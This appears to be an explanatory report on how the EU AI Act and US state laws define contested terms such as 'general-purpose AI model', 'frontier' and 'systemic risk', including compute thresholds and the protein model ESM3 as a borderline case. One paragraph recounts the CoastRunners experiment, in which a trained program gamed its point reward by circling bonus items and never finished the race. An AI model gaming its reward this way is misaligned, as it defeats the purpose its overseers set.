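# How laws define contested AI safety terms, and whether the definitions keep up

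## What happens to a disputed term when a law defines it?

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could ease four of the seven steps toward a biological attack. They also conclude that the European Union's AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, because a model that produces no human language seems to fall outside the EU's definition of a "general-purpose AI model". Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues instead that protein sequences are also a language and that the largest such models may already meet the definition.

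Disputes of this kind have multiplied since 2023, when governments began to put AI safety terms into law. Researchers still argue over what makes a model "general-purpose", which risks are "systemic", where the "frontier" of AI lies, and what counts as "red teaming" (roughly, deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm). Legislators chose a meaning for each term before researchers had agreed on one, often tied that meaning to something countable, and attached duties to it.

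A statutory definition gives a term a meaning for the purposes of one law. A Commonwealth drafting manual gives the example of "driver", which a law can define to include someone in a stationary car who is in a position to set it moving. Few people use the word that way, but under that law the person is a driver and has a driver's duties.

The AI terms work the same way. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model counts as one "with systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever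 is higher, from 2 August 2026. A provider has none of these duties if its model falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, however capable the model is.

The legal meaning also stays fixed until someone amends the law. Researchers can drop a word or stretch its meaning within a year, but courts and company lawyers have to apply the text as it stands. The wording spreads to other laws as well. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) trace almost every legal definition of AI to four earlier definitions. They found drafters reusing old wording in laws with quite different aims, with little awareness of the assumptions behind it. They argue that this wording now matters more in the United States because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened agencies' power to interpret unclear statutes.

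The main texts that fix the contested terms are these:

- The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, published on 12 July 2024 and amended in 2026.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and the Commission's guidelines, both of July 2025.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in "New York RAISE Act".
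- Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 as well.
- US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, revoked on 20 January 2025, and a further order of 2026.

### Settled and doubtful cases

Legal philosophers studied the difficulty of applying general words long before AI. In 1958 the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) explains that Hart was answering the legal realists, who thought that rules settle rather little. Hart thought they had focused too much on difficult appeals and overlooked how often a rule gives a plain answer.

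Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even a term's core meaning depends on the purpose of the rule. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. The law was meant to stop people like the second man, even though only the passenger was asleep.

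In AI law, a large chatbot trained on text from across the internet is a general-purpose AI model on any reading of the term, but ESM3 is a borderline case. The two sides argue about it much as Hart and Fuller did. Tech Policy Press argues from the meaning of the word "language", while Qureshi and colleagues appeal to the dangers the drafters feared, including biological weapons. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such a question with authority.

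### Why a crude rule can be the better one

Legislators mostly write laws around a proxy, a feature that is easy to measure and stands in for what they care about, rather than enacting the purpose itself, such as banning dangerous models or dangerous driving. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it fits badly. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen is a proxy for responsible driving. It is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive.

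Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour with one whose instructions are to "ensure safe driving". The first will ticket a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road and ignore someone doing 50 on ice. The second could get both cases right, but has to judge each car individually, and drivers cannot know beforehand what the officer will decide. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that a rule people can easily follow and enforce is often worth the errors it brings. DeCew, in a review of Schauer's book on rules, says that a rule is not defective just because it fits its purpose badly, but that the bad fit raises the question of whether to keep or revise it.

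A legal definition that covers too little may be harder to correct by interpretation than one that covers too much. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems a modest step, whereas widening the rule to exclude bears and pigs looks like a larger claim of power. By the same logic, a regulator who exempts a harmless AI model from a definition will probably meet less resistance than one who applies the definition to a model that its words do not cover.

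### When purpose, wording and effect come apart

LawAI's article calls these problems "governance misspecification", a name borrowed from technical AI safety, where specification is the problem of defining what an AI system is supposed to do. In 2016, for example, a team at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded it for points rather than for finishing ahead of the other boats, because points were easier to build into the training. The program learned to score higher by driving in tight circles through a cluster of bonus items. It crashed into other boats, occasionally caught fire, and never completed the course.

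Like that experiment, a law has a purpose, a text that serves as a proxy for the purpose, and an effect once officials and courts apply the text. A rule is misspecified when its effect fails to serve its purpose because the text is a poor proxy for that purpose. Ambiguity is a separate fault, since a perfectly clear rule can be misspecified, and the park rule may serve its purpose even though "vehicle" is ambiguous.

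One cause of this problem is careless drafting. The park's managers might write "vehicle" without considering bicycles, when a list or a statement of the rule's purpose would have prevented the dispute. The other cause is later technology. The managers may have chosen the word well when every vehicle moved on land or water, and then drones arrived. More careful drafting would not have helped much. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats AI as unusually exposed to both problems, since even developers understand poorly how their models work. Its example is "frontier", which means something like highly capable foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) whose abilities could endanger public safety. A definition based on those features would miss a dangerous model that was neither highly capable in general nor a foundation model.

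The concept is useful, but applying it requires knowing what a rule is for. The park rule might protect pedestrians, clean air or quiet, or some mixture that nobody could write down. The AI Act also has several stated aims, including innovation, health, safety and fundamental rights. Two people who disagree over whether ESM3's absence is a defect may disagree about how to weigh those aims, and analyzing the wording won't settle that. The evidence that technology laws go wrong especially often is also limited. It comes from historical cases selected for the article, without an in-depth comparison with laws on other subjects.

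### Training compute and how to estimate it

The most common proxy in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes its advantages. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders can in principle check it. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold applies to the companies with the most resources. Erben and colleagues consider it the best proxy available before a model's release, but warn that its link with capability has weakened.

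For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

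One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in the formula. The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the training texts. These corrections are often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

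The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a first indication, if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Recital 98 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, refers instead to models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data. The model in the worked example is big enough for the recital but falls just short of the compute threshold. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which brings its compute to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold.

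The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. Its *General FAQ* describes the compute test as "not an absolute rule". In Schauer's terms, the test is close to a rule of thumb. The three US state laws apply the term "frontier model" only to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is much closer to a posted speed limit.

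### Where a meaning can sit

A parameter count in the Act's preamble and a compute figure in the guidelines can diverge because different people write them, by different procedures. In the EU, the statute is the hardest text to change. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final version appeared three years later. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree again to reword a definition. They agreed on one package of amendments on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

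A delegated act is quicker because it lets the Commission change certain non-essential parts of the law without a new legislative procedure. The European Commission (2025) lists the compute threshold as one of these parts. Above this threshold, 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that go with systemic risk.

The Code of Practice is even less binding, and signing it is voluntary. It does not change the law's wording, but it sets out measures that providers can use to show they comply, and much of what the wording means in practice comes from these measures. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at its request. But the European Parliament points out that only the standards carry a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the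 Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

Guidelines are even easier to change, since the Commission can amend or withdraw them alone. It raised the threshold in its test for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP between the close of a public consultation on 22 May 2025 and the guidelines' publication on 18 July, after deciding that several of its reference models were unrepresentative. Academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them takes a risk. Adams and colleagues think easier revision is worth the loss of certainty, though they still expect the guidance to lag behind the latest developments.

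American executive orders can lose force faster than any of these. Executive Order 14110 defined "dual-use foundation model" in detail, but the definition ceased to apply when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025.

Company practice is the easiest layer to change, and it fills in a surprising amount of the law. The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate their training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP stays within that margin even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The provider must document its method and assumptions, but it is the first to judge whether its model exceeds the threshold.

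## What counts as a "general-purpose AI model", and what falls outside?

The threshold for systemic risk applies only to "general-purpose" models, a category that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not include. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, so software that ranks job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. Large language models fitted this scheme badly because their developers have no single use in mind.

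In the Council, the member states' governments began to fill the gap in late 2021. Their agreed position of December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, covered "general purpose AI systems", which providers intend for widely applicable functions such as translation or question answering. Parliament's position of June 2023 added "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Negotiators settled on "general-purpose AI model" in December 2023. The final wording keeps Parliament's emphasis on the model and its range of tasks and, like the Council's, applies however the provider releases the model. Sorting the companies along the supply chain into categories was also "no easy feat", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

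### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is in Article 3(63) of the Act, and most of its phrases leave something open:

- "An AI model". The Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but not AI models as such.
- "Trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the developer hides parts of the data and trains the model to fill them in. The words "including where" come before this phrase, so it describes a typical case and not a requirement.
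- "Displays significant generality". The Act never explains this. Recital 97 repeats the word "generality" without defining it.
- "Capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". There is no minimum number of tasks, no test for when two tasks are distinct, and no standard of competence.
- "Regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A download, a physical copy and access through an application programming interface (API) all count.
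- "Can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Other companies must be able to build on the model.

The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and recitals 98 and 99 suggest different readings. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training "should be considered to display significant generality". That sentence doesn't limit the subject of the data, so a large enough model of proteins or weather could qualify. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce content "such as" text, audio, images or video. That suggests something closer to a chatbot, although "such as" leaves room for other kinds of output.

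### How the guidelines narrowed it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, made a first attempt at a usable test in April 2025. Its working paper, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, differs from the final guidelines of July 2025 in several ways:

| | Working paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
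| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
| Output | Text or images | Language (text or speech), text-to-image or text-to-video |
| Legal effect | A presumption that the provider can rebut | An "indicative criterion" |
| Models without these outputs | May count if comparably general and capable | Count only "exceptionally" |
| When a modifier becomes a provider | After a fixed 3 × 10^21 FLOP | After more than a third of the original model's compute |

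Both compute figures come from an attempt to translate recital 98 into a single number. The recital mentions a "large amount of data" without specifying how much, so the AI Office looked at how much compute developers use to train models with roughly a billion parameters. Its four examples in April ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. After the Commission dropped the unrepresentative research models, it had eight examples, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Across the two lists, the compute for language models of this size differs by a factor of more than 200, so the threshold depends heavily on which models the Commission counted as typical.

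The language criterion has no direct basis in Article 3(63). The European Commission justifies it by arguing that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually do less, but the Commission includes them because they can produce a wide range of visual content from a text prompt.

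The Commission gives examples of models that fall outside the definition even though they were trained with 10^24 FLOP of compute. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it performs a narrow set of tasks. The Commission treats models the same way if they only read text aloud, compose songs, make sound effects, sharpen images or repair damaged ones. A model that plays chess or simulates the weather doesn't meet the criterion, because it produces neither language nor images from text.

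Article 3(63) had drawn heavy criticism for its vagueness, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) presents the guidelines as a narrower reading of it. The guidelines give most providers a quick answer, but in their examples the Commission never decides a case on the compute and language test alone. It always also asks whether the model can do many different things, a question the Act left open.

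### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The Commission considers this to happen when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is again based on compute, and is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

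The formula for training compute shows how demanding this is. Suppose that the original developer trained P parameters on D tokens, and that the modifier trains all of the same parameters on N more tokens. The modifier becomes a provider if

6 × P × N > (1/3) × 6 × P × D

The parameters cancel out, which leaves N > D/3, where N is the number of new training tokens and D is the number used to train the original model. For the Commission's example of a model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 1.1 trillion new ones. The cancellation also explains why the Commission dropped the fixed figure from April. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so people modifying large models would have reached a fixed figure with much less data.

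A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for such models.

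The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently reach this level, and it expects that most fine-tuning never will. Compute may be an even weaker proxy for modifications than it is for new models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points to dramatic performance gains from simple changes in how people adapt a model. A company could make a significant change of that kind with very little compute. The Commission's general standard would cover the change, but the one-third test would not.

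### ESM3 as the test case

ESM3 fits almost every phrase of the definition awkwardly. The American company EvolutionaryScale built this protein model in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) represented each protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, hid parts of each, and trained the model to fill in what was missing. A user can therefore enter the known or desired features of a protein and have the model generate the rest. The team used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that is only 58% identical to the closest known one. They estimate that natural fluorescent proteins this different are separated by more than 500 million years of evolution.

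Qureshi and colleagues compare ESM3 with each part of the definition. It easily meets the integration requirement, since other software can use its results to rank or screen protein designs. On generality, they note that even the smallest version exceeds the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, but recital 99 suggests that legislators had a much broader range of abilities in mind.

The phrase "wide range of distinct tasks" is harder to apply. ESM3 can invent new protein sequences, predict the structure of a given sequence, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, and label a protein's functions. A biologist would call these separate research problems, but someone else might see a single task, modelling proteins. The Act has no test for choosing between these descriptions. Biologists do call such models "general-purpose". *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary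 scale modeling protein language models* uses the term for ESM-1b, an early model in the same series. But biologists mean general within protein research, and it is unclear whether that is enough for the Act.

The guidelines give less support for including ESM3. The Commission values language as a means of communicating and reasoning, so it almost certainly means human language. Tech Policy Press's argument that protein sequences are also a language is therefore stronger under the Act, which has no language requirement, than under the guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that ESM3 receives no human language at any stage. In the supplement to the journal version of the ESM3 paper, Hayes and colleagues (2025) explain that users can describe a protein's function with keywords from a vocabulary of 68,103 terms, which the team extracted from written descriptions.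 The model can also predict these keywords, but choosing labels from a fixed list falls well short of generating language in the Commission's sense.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They reason that if a song generator with some command of human language is not general-purpose, a model with none cannot be. But the Commission excludes the song generator because it performs a narrow set of tasks, not because its language is poor. The guidelines also say that a model that fails the compute and language test can "exceptionally" count if it is general and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. ESM3 could in principle qualify that way, so its status depends on what counts as a distinct task.

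### Which ESM3 is above the line?

Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest ESM3 exceeds the guidelines' compute threshold tenfold, with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a mistake. Hayes, Rao and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, the one with 98 billion parameters, and so does the developer's own announcement, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. The supplement contains the number of training tokens for each version, which makes it possible to check them all with the usual formula:

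| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | 75 billion | 6.3 × 10^20 | No |
| Small, open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | No |
| Medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | No |
| Large | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |

The estimates agree well with the two figures the ESM3 team published, 6.72 × 10^20 for the basic small version and 1.07 × 10^24 for the large one. Qureshi and colleagues also pair the smallest version with 771 billion tokens, the number of unique tokens in the whole dataset. Even with that number, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^21, far below the threshold.

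The correction matters because the versions differ in who can use them. Anyone can download the small open version, which is why Qureshi and colleagues chose it for their analysis. Its compute is about one-fortieth of the threshold. The large version exceeds the threshold, but users can reach it only through the company's API, which has safety filters. Removing the language criterion would therefore not bring the open version within the guidelines' test.

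Other protein models are also small by this measure. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP for a 150-million-parameter version of ESM2, ESM3's predecessor, 1.6 × 10^21 for AMPLIFY-120M, and 6 × 10^21 for ProtBERT. A threshold based on the compute chatbot developers use will exclude all of these models, whatever the Commission decides about language.

### Would it matter if the Act covered ESM3?

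Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria by which the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Qureshi and colleagues read this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose, because the annex applies only to models that already do, and the drafters may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also handle genetic data. The American executive order of 2023 addressed biological models more directly, by setting a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

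Researchers disagree about how dangerous these tools are. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues (2025) hold that current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk, and that few robust models exist for assessing that risk. On this view, a tool would make a meaningful difference only if it changed the whole path to an attack by itself. The counterargument draws on a 2020 model by Sandberg and Nelson, in which making several steps easier effectively shortens the path and so raises the chance of success.

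Arithmetic illustrates both positions. If an attacker has to succeed at seven independent steps, the overall chance of success is the product of the seven probabilities. Making four of the steps one and a half times as likely to succeed multiplies that chance by about five. But if the chance was tiny to begin with, it remains tiny, and getting hold of materials and a laboratory may be so difficult that better software hardly matters. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats these practical obstacles as a single step, and that they rated each step by reading ESM3's documentation and using their own judgement, without measuring anything. Their case for regulation therefore rests on a plausible danger that nobody has yet quantified.

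They propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" and "distinct tasks" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and then designate it as a model with systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines by dropping the language criterion, adding an exemption from it, or introducing a test for generality within a specialised field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
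- The EU could use other laws, for example by adding biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, or by including rules for them in the proposed Biotech Act.

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and also want the Commission to update its guidelines. If the Commission removed only the language criterion, the large version of ESM3 would meet the test, but the freely available one would still fall below the compute threshold. A test for generality within a field would work better, provided the Commission also lowered or dropped the compute threshold for such models. Amending the Act would avoid the problem but requires a full legislative procedure. Export controls would not address misuse by people inside the EU.

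### Where a model ends and a system begins

Researchers also dispute what the words "an AI model" in the definition mean. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They trace most of the official wording to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and argue that its successive revisions made the boundary between models and systems less clear.

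The AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so the boundary between the two matters. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Sun and colleagues propose a more precise distinction for neural networks, in which the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs.

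One example from Sun and colleagues is AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers because components they had added around the underlying model had brought out the obscene output. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued in its own defence that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of facial data that regulators objected to. Sun and colleagues accept that differences in privacy law mostly decided where Clearview could keep operating, so the case is little guide to how courts would treat the distinction between a model and the components around it.

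This definition handles many cases well, but the distinction between a model and an interface can still be unclear, as it is in ESM3. ESM3's main network represents a protein's structure as tokens, and a separately trained decoder with about 700 million parameters turns them into three-dimensional coordinates. The decoder has trained parameters, like a model, but it also converts outputs into a usable form, like an interface.

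The Commission avoids some of these difficulties by reading "model" broadly. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider is part of the same model. The duties attached to a model still apply when it is built into a product. A company that puts its own model into an app and sells the app in the EU has also placed the model on the EU market. If a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer sells a product containing it in the EU, the developer is normally the model's provider. The customer becomes the provider only if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

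### Is generality the right thing to regulate?

Wang and colleagues think the category is a poor target for regulation. AI systems built for one kind of decision, such as hiring or lending, raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover many of them. A general-purpose model might screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts or produce computer code, and each use has its own risks and often its own body of law. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, so rules for the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would rather regulate applications and their consequences.

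They also warn that companies can design products to fall outside technical definitions. EU rules on genetically modified crops target one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can yield similar crops with comparable or greater risks.

Rules about use can miss the developer, who chooses the training data, builds the safeguards and decides who gets access. Courts are reluctant to hold the makers of general tools liable for what other people do with them, just as they do not blame telephone makers for crimes planned by phone. Wang and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a few developers control the core components that everyone else depends on, and they do not want to exempt those developers from responsibility. They accept technical criteria as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules about use are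 impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms.

Biological weapons may satisfy the first condition better than almost anything else. Using one is already illegal, people who plan an attack will ignore rules on software use, and penalties afterwards come too late. Peppin and Qureshi disagree about whether the risk from tools like ESM3 is plausible enough for the second condition. Even if it is, generality would be a strange criterion for finding such models. Qureshi and colleagues worry about ESM3's skill in one field, which would be no less dangerous if everyone agreed that the model was narrow. Their proposal to separate systemic risk from general-purpose status deals with this directly, whereas a broader reading of "general-purpose" would leave the Commission arguing about how many tasks a protein model performs.

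## How did "systemic risk" come to mean the dangers of the most capable models?

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" only for general-purpose models, and mainly for the most capable of them. Economists had used it for a failure that spreads from one institution to the next until a whole system stops working. That meaning does not depend on how capable any single institution is.

### From banks to platforms

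The classic case of systemic risk is the bank runs of the 1930s, when the collapse of one local bank brought down others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term through the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, a 1998 EU directive on payment systems and, after the 2008 crisis, the regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board. That regulation defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz defines it as the probability that one event will start a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Under either definition, a badly run bank poses no systemic risk if nobody else depends on it.

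The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 applied the term "systemic risk" to online platforms without defining it. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health or minors. The term kept its concern with spread from finance, but the concern is now with content spreading among users instead of losses spreading among banks. The idea of a breakdown mostly disappeared, since a platform can pose a systemic risk under the DSA while working as its owner intended.

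The number of people affected also came to be weighed against the severity of the harm. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes a study of Russian disinformation, done for the Commission, that considered both the danger of the content and the size of its audience. The more dangerous the content, the fewer people have to see it before the risk counts as systemic.

### The deal of December 2023

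The term "systemic risk" entered the AI Act at the end of the negotiations. Kutterer worked from a compromise proposal that the Spanish presidency of the Council distributed on 7 December 2023, a day before the political agreement. That same day, a speaker at a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing in Germany still used "high impact foundation models" and "foundation models with systemic risk" for the same group of models.

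The structure came largely from platform law. Like the DSA, the AI Act gives every provider some basic duties and a few providers much heavier ones. The right to contest a classification resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms, whereas a platform that disputes its status under the DSA has to go to court. Kutterer suspects that the DSA, the rush for a deal and that year's fierce debate about existential risk all influenced the result.

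But membership in the upper group depends on user numbers under the DSA and mainly on capabilities under the AI Act. Timing is one likely reason. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the think tank Bruegel, notes that regulators can learn a model's downloads or revenues only after the product is established.

### How Articles 3 and 51 fit together

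Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the "most advanced" general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to these capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build with it. The market impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The version Kutterer describes required both reach and harm, but the final text joins them with "or".

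Article 51(1) then determines which models belong to the class. There are two routes, and the European Commission's *Article 51* and European Commission's *Article 52* pages give the current rules for each:

| | Classification by capability | Designation by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | The model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, judged by Annex XIII |
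| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying the Commission within two weeks | The Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel |
| When duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| How to object | Arguments submitted with the notification | A request for reassessment after at least six months, with new reasons |

Providers plan their use of compute in advance, so they often have to notify the European Commission before they finish training a model. A provider that contests the classification must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Even after a successful objection, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

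The Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Kutterer reports that a model is presumed to have a high impact once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

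These criteria about reach fit badly with Article 3(65). A mediocre model with an enormous number of users could qualify for designation because of its impact, yet its risks would count as systemic only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities, which it does not have. One sentence on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page contains the same tension. It derives systemic risks from "particularly high capabilities" and then accepts reach as an alternative. The Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describe systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. That is a sensible solution, but it is broader than the Act's definition.

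Kutterer calls the definitions "tautologically structured", and the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* makes a similar complaint. The definitions are not strictly circular, since one can identify the most advanced models without knowing what a systemic risk is, but they are not very informative. A provider learns that systemic risks come from high capabilities and that high capabilities are those of the most advanced models, but not which capabilities are dangerous.

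### A class that moves with the frontier

Because the definition compares models with one another, a model's status could change even if the model doesn't. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it has no fixed level of capability in mind and expects the level to change as models improve. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act institutionalises the uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it.

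Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". Suppose a model released in 2025 gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Two years later it is no longer among the most advanced models, but it helps that person just as much. Hacker and colleagues add that if progress stalled, it would be unclear which of many similar models were the "most advanced".

In practice, an old model may not leave the class so easily. The compute presumption does not expire, and a provider submits its arguments against classification with its notification, so the Commission compares the model with others available at that time. Article 52 gives the provider no explicit way to reopen the matter when competitors' models overtake its own, unless the Commission had designated the model. An old model is more likely to leave the class because the Commission raises the compute threshold.

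New models may be the bigger problem. The provider of a model released in 2027 that is only as capable as the most advanced models of 2025 could rebut the presumption, even though an equally capable model belonged to the class two years earlier. The Commission could still designate the model for its impact, but would then have to make the case itself.

One reason to want a moving class is that society may adapt to more advanced models, as the European Commission mentions. Another is that one more model with a dangerous ability adds only a little danger if the ability is already freely available. The Code of Practice applies the second reason to theft when it exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can download a more capable one. This reason is weaker for abilities that are scarce only because the providers of older models still have to guard them. If those providers lost their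 duties, they could relax their safeguards and make the abilities common.

### Does high capability settle the matter?

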